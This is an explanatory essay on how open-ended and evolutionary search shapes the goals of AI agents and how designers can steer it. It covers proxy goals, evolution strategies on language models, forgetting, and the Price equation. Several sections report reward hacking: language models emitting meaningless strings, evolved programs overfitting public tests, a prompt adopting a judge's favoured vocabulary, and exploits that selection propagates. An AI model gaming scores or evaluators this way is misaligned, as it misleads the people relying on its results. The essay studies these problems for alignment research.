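# Shaping the Goals of AI Systems Produced by Open-Ended Search

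## What open-ended search is and how its agents come to have goals

Open-ended search is a family of computing methods that keep producing new and different artefacts, such as agents, environments or algorithms, without converging on one answer. Many of these methods grew out of evolutionary computation, which imitates biological evolution by generating many variants, keeping some, and using those as the parents of the next round. When the artefacts are agents (programs or robots that act in an environment), the search affects both their goals and how skilfully they pursue them. The designer can rarely specify those goals directly. How much the designer's other choices can control them is an open problem with no established procedure, and the evidence is scattered across artificial life, evolutionary robotics, animal breeding and machine learning.

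### Variation, heredity and selection

Evolution happens wherever there is replication, variation and differential fitness, meaning that some variants leave more copies than others. This formula comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used it as the starting point for experiments on self-copying programs.

Suppose we simulate a hundred robot vacuum cleaners that are identical except for the angle each one turns when it hits a wall. We run each robot in a simulated room, weigh the dirt it collects, delete the worst fifty, and copy the other fifty with a small random error in each copy's angle. If turning 130 degrees works better than turning 90, the average angle will move towards 130 as we repeat this process, even if nobody knows why 130 is better. The copying errors can produce better angles than any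 in the original population, and inheritance preserves those improvements so that each round doesn't start from scratch.

An evolutionary algorithm is this procedure written as a loop:

1. Start with a population of candidates, either random or copied from one hand-written ancestor.
2. Run every candidate and record how it does.
3. Pick the parents. The rule for doing so is the selection criterion.
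4. Make new variants from the parents with a variation operator, which may be random mutation, recombination of two parents, or a language model that edits code.
5. Add the variants to the population, or to an archive of past candidates, discard whatever no longer fits, and go back to step 2.

A candidate's fitness is the number of descendants it leaves, or the score that determines that number. A lineage is a candidate together with its ancestors or descendants.

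In ordinary neural network training, by contrast, the designer writes a loss, which is a number that measures error. Calculus then gives the gradient, the direction in which to nudge each of the network's weights so that the loss falls. The evolutionary loop only has to run candidates and compare them, so it also works on program code, robot bodies and learning rules, where no gradient exists. The drawback is that a score applies to the whole candidate, including habits that merely came along with the useful ones.

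### From a single objective to open-ended search

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) uses the term "directed search" for the usual practice in machine learning, which is to write down an objective that reflects the desired outcome and then adjust parameters to meet it. Evolving the vacuum cleaners is also directed search, because one score ranks them all, so a search can be evolutionary without being open-ended.

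Quality-diversity search looks for the best candidate of each of many kinds. It files candidates in an archive by measured features of their behaviour, called descriptors, such as how often each of a robot's feet touches the ground, and compares each candidate only with others of the same kind. MAP-Elites is the best-known version. Population-based training is narrower, since it ranks all its candidates by a single score. It trains a group of neural networks side by side using gradients, and from time to time replaces the weak ones with copies of the strong ones, slightly altering settings such as the learning rate.

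Open-ended search drops the expectation of a final answer. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, gave this idea a formal definition. An observer watches a system produce a sequence of artefacts and keeps a statistical model that predicts later ones from earlier ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting artefact T after seeing the first t. The system shows novelty if, however long the observer has watched before freezing the model, something harder to predict always lies further ahead:

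for every t and every T > t there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

It is learnable if a longer history always improves the prediction:

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T.

A system is open-ended for that observer if both conditions hold. A television showing random static fails the first because, once the observer has learned the distribution of the noise, they have nothing new to learn. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary, unrelated channels fails the second because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

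AlphaGo, the Go program that improved by playing against itself, counts as open-ended for human observers. Its successive strategies surprised experts, and experts who studied them got better at playing against it. AdA, an agent trained on an enormous range of simulated 3D tasks, counts as open-ended only for a while, because its novelty levels off after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues say that language models trained on a fixed dataset are not open-ended, because an observer could eventually learn everything there is to predict about the data.

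Both conditions are about prediction, so a system could satisfy them while producing agents with any goals. Open-endedness makes the future of a search hard to foresee, and Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position* that an observer may certify today's artefacts as aligned with human values and find that later, more novel ones are not. They also concede that novelty and learnability alone do not imply this failure, because establishing it requires a separate measure of alignment.

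### From Tierra to language models

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, the classic early system. Ray, a biologist, built a virtual computer and placed in its memory a single program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself. A scheduler called the "slicer" gave each program processor time in turn. Random bit flips corrupted some of the copies. Once memory filled up, a "reaper" deleted programs, mostly the old and the error-prone. Ray didn't score the programs, and the only selection was that those that copied themselves more effectively became more common.

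Parasites appeared within the first few million executed instructions. A single flipped bit can create one kind by making a program treat the middle of its code as the end. The program then measures itself as 45 instructions long and produces an offspring without the copying routine, which reproduces by running a neighbour's routine. Later came hyper-parasites, which captured the parasites' processor time, then programs that could replicate only in groups, then cheats that exploited the groups. Ray planned none of these, but he did set the rule linking processor time to program length. That rule strongly influenced which programs appeared, even though it didn't refer to parasites or strategies. Small parasites proliferated when the rule favoured short programs, and program length grew when it favoured long ones, in one run past 23,000 instructions.

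Avida, a platform inspired by Tierra, gives the experimenter more control. Lenski and colleagues gave its digital organisms extra processor time for performing nine logic functions. The reward grew with difficulty, up to a 32-fold speed-up for the hardest, EQU, which compares two strings of bits position by position. The simpler functions served as stepping stones to EQU. When all nine functions were rewarded, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. When only EQU was rewarded, none of 50 did, although those populations tried more genotypes on average.

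In the lineage that Lenski and colleagues followed most closely, 18 of the 111 steps up to EQU lowered fitness when they occurred. Most of these did little harm and may have spread alongside useful changes. But one cut fitness by more than half, and EQU disappeared when the researchers reversed it. EQU is an ability rather than a goal, but the result also matters for selecting goals. Rewarding only the desired outcome may never produce it, so a designer sometimes has good reason to reward something else.

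Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley took that idea further with novelty search, which rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones and ignores progress towards any objective. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, then proposed applying search to AI research itself. An AI-generating algorithm would learn the neural network architectures, learning algorithms and training environments that researchers now design by hand. Clune says the approach need not be evolutionary, since gradient methods could run the outer loop, or open-ended, since it could stop on reaching a fixed target. He also thought it more dangerous than building AI piece by piece, partly because designers have less control over the values of the resulting AI.

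Since 2025, language models have taken over much of the work of making variants. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system for discovering algorithms, a person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026). A language model then proposes edits, the evaluator scores the results, and the system stores good programs in a database that it uses to write later prompts. *AgentDiscover* (2026) contrasts this loop, which people fixed in advance, with newer systems that hand more of the search to agents. In one of them, Meta-Harness, a coding agent reads every earlier candidate with its scores and decides what to change next. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the candidates are coding agents that modify their own code.

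Most current systems are therefore hybrids, with gradient-trained parts inside a selection loop. AlphaEvolve's language model learned from data by gradient descent before the search began, and the search does not retrain it on the problem at hand. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out that some rival methods do. POET, which evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that cross them, also trains those agents between rounds of selection. A hybrid agent's goal may come partly from the pretrained model and partly from the selection around it, and changing the selection criterion does not necessarily change what came from the pretrained model.

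### Intended goal, selection criterion, acquired goal

Ecoffet and colleagues separate three layers at which something like a goal exists. The designer's ideal objective (here, the intended goal) is what the resulting agents should pursue, including the unstated wish that they do no harm. The algorithm's explicit incentives (here, the selection criterion) are the rule it actually uses to keep or copy candidates. The emergent agents' own incentives (here, the acquired goal) are what they actually pursue. The selection criterion can differ from the intended goal, and the acquired goal can differ from the selection criterion.

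In the vacuum cleaner example, the first gap is between what the owner wants, a clean floor and an undamaged house, and the criterion, which is the weight of dirt collected. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine a robot that punctures its own bag and picks up the same dirt forever. Such a robot would win every round under this criterion.

The second gap can remain even after the criterion is repaired to score the state of the floor and deduct for breakages. The robots might learn during their lifetimes from an inner reward, a signal inside the agent that the search has shaped. If the dirt is dark and the floors are pale in every training room, a robot whose inner reward rises when dark specks disappear will score as well as one whose inner reward tracks dirt, so selection on those scores cannot favor either. In a house with a speckled carpet, the first robot will scrub at the pattern until its battery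 runs out. Removing dark specks is a proxy goal, which scores nearly as well as the intended goal during the search but leads to different behavior elsewhere.

Both gaps have real counterparts. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) studied 121 runs of four language-model search frameworks and re-scored the winning programs from the competitive programming tasks on private tests the search had not used. Two of the four frameworks had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems scored. On one problem, one framework gained 1,606 rating points on the private test, while another lost 1,610 even though its public score improved. These searches produced programs rather than agents, so they show only the first gap, but it occurs even with an exact, automatic evaluator. Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the second gap with human appetite. Hunger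 helped people survive when food was scarce, but in rich countries more people now die of obesity or drug addiction than of starvation.

Directed search also has both gaps, but its criterion usually translates directly from what the designer wants. For example, someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the criterion is more often a guess about which pressures will eventually yield something good, as in Avida, where rewarding eight simpler functions led to the ninth. Selection also depends partly on the surroundings. Once parasites fill Tierra's memory, programs that resist them have an advantage, although Ray's code does not specify this. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy, who sets incentives and conditions but does not specify the product.

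Researchers disagree about how much this changes. Rohin Shah, summarising the paper in the Alignment Newsletter's *Newsletter #115*, expected the safety work to be much like that for agents trained by deep reinforcement learning (learning from reward with large neural networks), but harder. Sheth and colleagues argue that the problem is of a different kind because an open-ended system has no fixed objective to check an agent against. Which view fits better seems to depend on the system. Where someone has written an evaluator, as in AlphaEvolve, Shah's view fits well because there is a score that can be wrong in familiar ways. In a simulated world like Tierra, there is no score to correct, so a designer who dislikes the outcome has to change the environment.

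Ecoffet and colleagues note that a gap between the criterion and the acquired goal is not always a loss. Natural selection rewarded survival and reproduction, yet people also pursue justice, art and friendship, and use contraception. Much of what humans value came from departing from the criterion. This is a good reason not to aim for a tight match when the criterion is only a stand-in for what designers want. Still, designers can't count on such a gap turning out well. The people who approve of where human goals ended up are themselves products of the process, and one favourable case does not show that other searches will lead to goals their designers would like.

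### When an evolved agent has a goal

To say that an evolved agent has a goal is to predict how it will behave when circumstances change. If the target moves, the usual route is blocked, or the scene looks different, an agent with that goal will tend to find another way to the same outcome. The agent need not be conscious or contain a written statement of the goal. But identifying the goal requires more than one situation, because many goals fit the agent's behaviour equally well in a single situation, as with the two robots on the pale floor.

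Much behaviour that looks purposeful fails this test. A Tierra parasite lacks its own copying routine. When it calls one, the virtual computer searches nearby memory for a match, which makes the parasite seem to hunt for hosts. Ray reports that when hosts are scarce, most parasites have no such routine within reach. Their calls fail, and the resulting errors bring their deletion closer, but they have no other method to try. Describing this behaviour as a strategy is harmless as long as nobody expects the parasite to adapt.

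An agent does not necessarily have the selection criterion as its goal. Selection for reproduction does not give an organism the goal of reproducing. It preserves whatever reflexes, drives or plans accompanied reproduction in the ancestors' surroundings, only some of which are goals. Ecoffet and colleagues accordingly speak of agent incentives only for agents that can learn, and say that such agents "in effect" optimise them. Many evolved artefacts, such as a faster program for multiplying matrices, have no acquired goal.

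### The choices a designer still has

A designer who cannot set an acquired goal by hand can still decide a good deal, roughly in this order:

1. How new variants arise, and which kinds of change the variation operator makes likely.
2. How strongly to select and on which measurable trait, with an estimate beforehand of how far that will move a goal.
3. What the score counts when it decides which agents reproduce.
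4. Which kinds of novelty earn a place in the archive.
5. Which environments the agents evolve in, and so which proxy goals can pass for the intended one.
6. Where in the agent its goal is stored, and whether the search can alter that part.
7. Who competes with whom, and who shares in a success.
8. Which tests and inspections a candidate must pass before it reproduces.
9. Who controls copying once agents design their own successors.
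10. What to change in an agent after the search has ended, and how to keep later training or selection from undoing the change.

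## Choosing how new variants are proposed when there is no gradient

A search can only select among the variants it proposes, so a designer must first choose the variation operator, the method that generates them. This choice hardly arises in gradient training, because the gradient supplies a change for every weight. Without a gradient, a designer can estimate one from the scores of random variants, or keep the best variants and let the variation operator determine the direction of change.

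### Estimating a gradient from scores

Evolution strategies, a family of methods dating from the 1960s, now mostly take the estimating route. The algorithm makes many slightly altered copies of a model, scores each one, and computes

g = (1/(nσ)) Σ F(θ + σε_i) ε_i

Here θ is the list of the current model's weights, and n is the number of variants. For variant i, ε_i is a list of random numbers, one per weight, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The number σ sets the size of the changes, and F(θ + σε_i) is the variant's score. The sum weights each random direction ε_i by its variant's score, and the search then moves θ a small step along g.

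The robot vacuum cleaner's only weight is its turning angle. If the parent turns 100 degrees, σ = 10, and the random draws are +1 and −1, then the two variants turn 110 and 90 degrees. If they collect 52 and 48 grams of dirt, then g = (52 − 48)/(2 × 10) = 0.2 grams per degree, which is the slope between those two points on a graph of dirt collected against turning angle.

With many weights the argument runs as follows. For a smooth score and a small σ,

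F(θ + σε) ≈ F(θ) + σ ε·∇F(θ).

If we multiply both sides by ε and average over many draws, the first term on the right vanishes because ε averages to zero. The second becomes σ∇F(θ) because the entries of ε are independent and have variance 1. Dividing by σ gives the gradient.

Many useful scores are not smooth, since a program either passes a test or fails it. The estimator g still works, but it estimates the gradient of a smoothed objective, F_σ(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)], which is the average score of the variants around θ. Moving θ shifts the bell curve the variants are drawn from but does not change F, so we only need to differentiate the bell curve. Its derivative with respect to θ is the curve times ε/σ. Therefore ∇F_σ(θ) = E[F(θ + σε) ε]/σ, and g averages n samples of F(θ + σε) ε/σ. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give this result in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* and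 add that current practice is to standardise the scores, measuring each in standard deviations above or below the round's average.

Despite the name, the algorithm discards every variant and moves the parent, which can improve even when every variant is worse than it. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, saw this when they fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B, a language model with about seven billion weights, on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown, a task of combining given numbers to reach a target. Partway through training, almost none of the 30 variants in each round beat the parent, so a rule that accepted only improved variants would have stalled, yet the parent's score kept rising. In a space with billions of dimensions, random perturbations all have nearly the same length, so each variant loses about the same amount from its distance to the parent.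 The remaining differences between scores still carry information about the gradient, and the weighted sum uses them.

Dailey and colleagues also tried moving the parent towards only the best of the 30 variants, with the step shrunk to the size of a normal update. The model improved, but less than with the weighted sum. Their simplified analysis, which assumes the score is linear in the model's d weights, suggests this is because a step towards the single best variant contains only a little over a third as much movement along the gradient as a weighted-sum step of the same length. With n variants and step size α, one weighted-sum update moves the parent an expected distance α along the gradient and roughly α√(d/n) in unrelated directions. For seven billion weights and 30 variants, the unrelated movement is about 15,000 times the movement along the gradient. Training still works because the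 movement along the gradient points the same way round after round.

### How much a selection step conveys

Picking one winner out of 1,000 variants conveys at most log₂ 1,000 (about 10) bits of information, because ten yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one item in a thousand. It conveys less if some variants were more likely to win from the start. A complete ranking of the same variants could convey about 8,500 bits, so a search that keeps only the winner discards most of the information its evaluations could have provided.

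One selection step can shift behaviour only by a limited amount. For the case where a language model writes n outputs and a scorer picks the best, Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, quotes a bound on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The divergence of the winner's distribution from the model's original one is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which for n = 1,000 is 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits. The probability of any particular behaviour is also limited. If a behaviour has probability p in one output, the winner shows it with probability at most np, since it must first appear among the n outputs. One round of best-of-1,000 can therefore raise a one-in-a-million behaviour to at most one in a thousand. If the winners become parents and pass the behaviour on, the next round can multiply its probability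 again.

A gradient has a component for every weight and so carries more information than selection, but part of that extra information is not about what the designer wants. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard method for training language models by reinforcement learning, samples several responses to a prompt and makes the above-average ones more likely. If a checker marks each response pass or fail, it supplies at most one bit per response. Backpropagation, which traces an output back through the network, then identifies which weights produced the response, but not whether the checker measures the right thing. GRPO, like selection, therefore gets little information about the intended goal. Training on worked examples supplies much more, because each example contains the answer.

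Coarse rewards can leave a round of search with no direction, because all the variants being compared may get the same score. Cho and Han note in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* that fine-tuning succeeds with a population of one when the reward gives graded credit for the probability of the correct answer, whereas pass-or-fail rewards often need a population of about 30. They attribute this largely to how the reward is designed and normalised.

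### Which alignment tools survive

Without a usable gradient, a designer can't correct single examples. Supervised training can compare one bad answer with a better one and adjust the weights responsible. A selection rule usually ranks candidates by their total score, so a candidate that behaves very well in 990 situations and terribly in ten can beat one that is merely decent in all 1,000. Recording the result for each situation helps the designer notice this, but the search must still happen to produce a variant that fixes the ten cases.

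Penalties are less effective in a selection loop for a similar reason. In gradient training, a designer can penalise a pattern in a network's internal activity, and the gradient shows how to change the network to reduce it. In a selection loop, the designer can still measure the pattern and subtract a penalty from the score, but other parts of the score can offset the penalty, and it doesn't show what to change.

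Reinforcement learning on language models often includes a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model, to preserve the model's general behaviour while it learns a task. Evolution strategies can't backpropagate such a penalty, but they can pull the weights directly towards their starting values after each update. Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026) call this anchored weight decay in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*. When the variants are programs or prompts, it is harder to decide how to measure their distance from the original. Wahi points out that a one-line instruction can change behaviour substantially while a long addition may do little, so limiting the size of edits does not limit how much behaviour changes.

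An advantage of selection is that it can use any criterion that someone can apply to a finished candidate, including a unit test, a human verdict or the outcome of a year in a simulated world. Nobody has to work out which of a million actions caused the outcome. The next steps listed in a conference poster by Qiu and colleagues, whose experiments are described next, include rewards that depend on the model as a whole and models whose weights take only discrete values.

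Selection also lets a designer reject candidates outright. A large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh a penalty for deception, but a candidate that fails a test for deception can be prevented from leaving descendants. This is probably the most valuable tool a designer gains, but it is only as good as the test, and if nearly every variant fails, the search has little to work with. Rejection is also harder to apply in evolution strategies, where a bad variant only gets a negative weight and the resulting parent is a new model that was not among the variants tested. A designer who wants to reject models outright there has to test the parent as well. According to Dailey and colleagues, scoring the parent takes one extra evaluation per round.

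### Evolution strategies on language models

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, first released in September 2025, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026) showed that evolution strategies can work on models with billions of weights, which most researchers had until recently assumed was impossible. They fine-tuned seven models, with between half a billion and eight billion weights, on Countdown. They used 30 variants per round, where earlier work on far smaller networks had used 10,000 or more. The method beat every reinforcement learning baseline they ran. It raised the three-billion-weight Qwen model's accuracy from 10.0% to 60.5%, compared with 43.8% for the best baseline. They tuned the baselines separately for each model but used one set of settings for their own method.

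In a second experiment, which bears more directly on goals, Qiu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions briefly. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer, such as "Red" for "Name one primary color", so nonsense of the right length would have received the maximum reward.

Each configuration ran four times for 1,000 rounds. GRPO with a KL penalty of zero or 0.01 sometimes hacked the reward by producing short strings of meaningless symbols. Raising the penalty to 0.0167 stopped this, and GRPO then reached a mean reward of 0.911 with a divergence of 1.591 from the original model. Evolution strategies had no penalty and produced no such hacking in either reported configuration. One reached a reward of 0.919 with a divergence of 0.813, and the other 0.889 with a divergence of 0.274.

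Qiu and colleagues offer two main explanations. First, reinforcement learning adds randomness at every token, so it has many chances to find a single action that games the reward, whereas evolution strategies perturb the weights once and the resulting variant then answers deterministically. Second, evolution strategies raise the average score of a group of variants, so they favour solutions that still work after small changes to the weights. Suppose a hack scores 10 but works in only one variant out of 20, while the others score 2. Its average is 2.4, which is lower than that of an honest solution that scores 5 in every variant. Qiu and colleagues also propose a broader account, in which noise in the weights smooths a jagged reward landscape, but they call it a hypothesis that still lacks direct evidence.

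If the averaging explanation is right, averaging penalizes only hacks that fail under perturbation. Meaningless symbols may be a fragile trick of this kind, but flattering a judge or tracking dark specks instead of dirt could be a broad and stable habit that keeps its full score. The experiment covers one model and one simple reward. The later studies described below measure accuracy, drift and forgetting, so they don't test whether reward hacking also falls with other models or rewards.

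### Drift and forgetting

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) challenges the accuracy result. It compared evolution strategies with GRPO on two small models and four tasks, and GRPO was more accurate in seven of the eight comparisons. Most gaps were a few points, but on Countdown one Llama model reached 15.2% with evolution strategies and 37.6% with GRPO.

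Their more serious criticism is that evolution strategies change more than performance on the trained task. As they trained a model on Countdown with this method, its performance on HellaSwag, an older commonsense test, kept falling after Countdown accuracy had levelled off, and ended about 10% below its best. With GRPO, HellaSwag performance stayed stable. Evolution strategies also moved the model's weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO did.

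Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a model on four tasks in sequence and traced the extra movement of the weights under evolution strategies to a random walk. Most directions in weight space barely affect the score, so the part of each update unrelated to the score accumulates in them. In their theory, the expected squared length of this accumulated part after T rounds is α²dT/n, which grows with the number of weights, d, and shrinks with the number of variants, n. They also found that evolution strategies do not always keep divergence low. Training on mathematics shifted the model's behaviour on chemistry questions by 0.62 nats with evolution strategies and 0.01 with GRPO. With evolution strategies, general knowledge fell by 3.7 points, but instruction-following rose by 2.2.

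Schweighofer and colleagues, several of whom worked on the original study, replied that "forgetting" is often drift that later reverses. In one of their runs, HellaSwag accuracy dropped by 8% over 300 rounds and then recovered. They also found a case where GRPO caused severe forgetting. Average accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 5.2 points with 30 variants per round, but by only 0.6 with 128. With 30 variants, anchored weight decay reduced that drop to about one point, but it also reduced the 45-point gain on Countdown by 1 to 1.5 points.

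Ba and colleagues attribute the earlier forgetting results to overfitting on a small training set, and they report that abilities outside the training task mostly held up in their own runs. Overfitting may well contribute, but it doesn't easily explain why Schweighofer and colleagues could remove most of the forgetting by adding variants while still training on only 200 examples. The random walk explanation does predict this result. Ba and colleagues also found that they could undo most of the smaller weight changes and keep most of the gain, which suggests that much of the change in the weights was unnecessary for the task.

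Those loosely constrained directions may include some that affect a model's goals. If earlier training made a model honest and the new score doesn't measure honesty, nothing in the score preserves that trait. Schweighofer and colleagues leave open whether alignment and safety degrade in this way and whether anchoring would protect them. Until someone has checked, it seems wise to anchor the weights and measure the important traits in every round.

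### Random mutation and restricted encodings

The variation operator has even more influence when a search keeps its best variants instead of averaging them. A hundred rounds of selecting the best of 1,000 variants provide at most about 1,000 bits of information, while a thousand-line program contains tens of thousands of bits even after compression. The rest has to come from the starting program and the variation operator.

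Even random mutation produces some changes more often than others. The two robots described earlier score alike on pale floors, but one has an inner reward that tracks dirt and the other has one that tracks dark specks. In this example, copying errors turn a dirt-tracker into a speck-tracker in 2% of copies and do the reverse in 0.5%. Selection on these scores favors neither type, so a large population settles where the errors balance, at 0.02/(0.02 + 0.005), or 80% speck-trackers. If we add a speckled carpet to the tests, and it reduces speck-trackers' descendants by a tenth, their share settles near 19%. The Price equation, the standard accounting of evolutionary change, has a separate term for such copying effects.

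In real systems, random mutation is usually more likely to remove a safety check than to create one, because a single deletion can disable a check but writing one takes many coordinated changes. A designer who relies on random mutation can therefore expect any safeguard that does not raise the score to decay. Similarly, a single flipped bit in Tierra turned a self-copying program into a parasite.

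A restricted encoding addresses this by making some changes impossible. For example, a vacuum cleaner whose only heritable trait is its turning angle will not evolve to puncture its own bag. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system for mathematical discovery, lets the search rewrite only one function in an otherwise fixed program, so the search cannot change the scoring code.

The guarantee covers only what the encoding cannot express. A neural network or a general programming language can express almost any behaviour, and limiting the number of adjustable weights does not necessarily limit what they do. Wahi notes that an ordinary language model gives every possible output some probability, however small, so unlikely outputs and excluded outputs need separate treatment. A harmless-looking edit can also have large effects if the environment gives the program access to the file containing the answers.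 Restrictions can also remove stepping stones, which Avida's populations needed to reach the hardest function. It makes sense to restrict the parts of an agent where novelty has little value, such as its permissions and scoring code, and to leave the rest free.

### Language models as variation operators

Older self-improving systems had to search through raw machine code or network weights, where nearly every change is useless. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that language models greatly reduce the search space for viable changes. Choosing the best of 1,000 edits takes about ten bits of selection, and it yields much more improvement when the edits are plausible than when they are random.

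FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in 2024, used this advantage in a simple form. It showed a language model two earlier versions of a function, ordered by score, and asked for the next one. It ran the result, discarded it if it crashed or gave invalid output, and otherwise stored it for later prompts. AlphaEvolve (2025) extended the method from a single function to whole programs:

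1. The user marks which blocks of a program the system may rewrite, and supplies an evaluator that returns one or more scores.
2. The system picks a parent program from its database and writes a prompt containing that program, some other successful ones, their scores and any instructions from the user.
3. Google's Gemini models propose edits. A fast model supplies many ideas, and a stronger one supplies fewer but better ones.
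4. The system applies the edits and runs the evaluator, starting with cheap tests so that hopeless programs drop out early.
5. The new program and its scores go into the database, which keeps separate subpopulations and borrows from MAP-Elites to preserve variety.

One result was a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method known for such matrices since 1969. A designer can intervene at several points, but some controls are stronger than others. The model cannot remove the restriction set by the marked blocks in step 1. It may ignore an instruction in step 2, such as "keep the safety check", but the evaluator in step 4 can enforce that instruction if someone writes a test for it.

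Later systems move more of these decisions into the search. ShinkaEvolve, which Sakana AI released in 2025, rejects edits that are too similar to earlier programs and sends more requests to whichever language models have recently produced the largest improvements. The search therefore selects among language models as well as programs. If one model finds loopholes in the evaluator more readily than another, the search will send it more requests because of its apparent improvements.

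The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, applies the loop to coding agents. It picks an agent from an archive, and a language model examines that agent's failed tasks and suggests an improvement. The agent then edits its own code, and the system tests the result. A working descendant joins the archive even if it isn't the best so far. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) mentions AIDE², a 2026 research agent that likewise modifies its own code and evaluates the results. It also describes OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that its agents had proposed a resolution of the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. By OpenAI's account, about 10,000 agents worked at once, trying different formulations, sharing partial findings and building on the promising ones. They reached the proposed solution in about 88 hours and spent another 17 verifying it in the proof checker Lean.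 In a search like this, each agent judges which of the others' ideas are worth pursuing, so proposing and selecting are no longer separate stages.

### Whether a proposing model's dispositions carry over

If the model that writes the variants is honest and careful, it is reasonable to expect some of those traits to carry over into the variants. The model will propose deceptive code less often than a random process or a malicious model would, so selection will have fewer deceptive variants to promote. It can also add checks and explain its edits in terms that a reviewer can follow. The link is more direct in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where the search evolves tools and procedures around a language model but does not retrain the model itself, so much of the finished agent's behaviour comes from that model.

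There is also evidence that a model can pass on its dispositions through seemingly unrelated data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues trained a model to prefer owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and then trained another copy of the same base model on those sequences. The second model came to prefer owls too. The effect did not appear when the two models had different base models. Harmful traits can pass between models in the same way, and the finding applies to searches in which a model writes training data for its successors.

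When a model proposes the edits, good behaviour on average is not enough, because selection can keep a rare exploit if it scores well. A model that writes an exploit in only one of every 10,000 edits has about a 63% chance of writing at least one in a run of 10,000. If that exploit gets the top score, the search will copy it and show it to the model as an example of success. Exploits can also arise without anyone intending them. Wahi describes a production system in which a changed prompt raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the vocabulary the automated judge favoured, while precision at identifying defects stayed the same.

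*SpecBench* (2026) reports that reward hacking is common when language models repeatedly optimise code, and that the gap between the visible score and a private one widens with more steps. Having the model critique its own work reduced hacking only in a narrow range of conditions on one benchmark and did not consistently help on the other.

A more basic objection is that a model's goals are distinct from the goals of the systems it writes. An honest model can write a learning rule or an inner reward without knowing what an agent trained with it will pursue. Its honesty may lead it to report that uncertainty but doesn't remove it.

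It seems best to rely on inheritance only where the proposing model itself will act, and to treat its good character elsewhere as a helpful starting bias that selection can wear away. One could test this directly by running the same search twice with the same evaluator, using two proposing models of similar skill but different dispositions, and comparing how the resulting agents behave in situations the score did not cover.

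### Who directs the variation

Lo and Zhao distinguish three ways in which a population can adapt. In Darwinian evolution, individuals inherit fixed behaviour, and the population changes only because some leave more descendants than others. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn during their lives and pass on what they learned. Population-based training is close to this, since its copies inherit weights that gradient descent has already improved. In agent-directed evolution, individuals decide how many variants of themselves to try, generate and evaluate them, and keep the best for further learning.

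One mathematical model reduces behaviour to a single number, f, the probability of choosing action A over action B. The environment rewards A with probability p and B otherwise, and individuals that choose wrongly leave no offspring. A lineage grows fastest in the long run when f = p, and any other value slows its growth by the KL divergence between the two probabilities. Darwinian adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the right behaviour starts out rare. When learning is effective enough, Lamarckian adaptation is faster than Darwinian, and agent-directed adaptation is faster still. Adding variants always speeds up adaptation, but on hard problems the benefit approaches a limit.

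All of this assumes that the agents evaluate their variants against the right target. Suppose the environment favours A 70% of the time, but the agents' evaluator is built around 50%. Learning and search will move f to 0.5, where the lineage loses about 8% of its potential growth each generation even though its measured performance looks perfect. A lineage that tries more variants reaches 0.5 sooner, but this doesn't reduce the loss. Lo and Zhao find that natural selection acting on real outcomes can eventually correct the population's behaviour, though perhaps slowly.

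## Estimating what selection will do to a goal

Whether a goal spreads through a population depends on how many offspring the agents with that goal leave and how many of those offspring still have it. These two effects can oppose each other. A few equations from evolutionary biology and animal breeding let a designer estimate each effect and add them up.

### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory, found the most general of these equations around 1970. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it from definitions alone. Give each agent i a number z_i for some trait. For a goal, z_i could be 1 if the agent has it and 0 if it doesn't, so that the average, z̄, is the share of agents with the goal. Let q_i be the agent's share of the population, w_i its number of offspring, and w̄ the average number of offspring. The agent's descendants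 then make up a share q_i′ = q_i w_i/w̄ of the next generation. If z_i′ is the average trait among those descendants, the population average changes by

Δz̄ = Σ q_i′ z_i′ − Σ q_i z_i = Σ (q_i′ − q_i) z_i + Σ q_i′ (z_i′ − z_i).

The last step only adds and subtracts Σ q_i′ z_i. Substituting q_i w_i/w̄ for q_i′ gives the Price equation:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄.

E is the average over all parents, Δz is the difference in z between a parent and its offspring, and Cov(w, z) is the covariance, E(wz) − w̄z̄.

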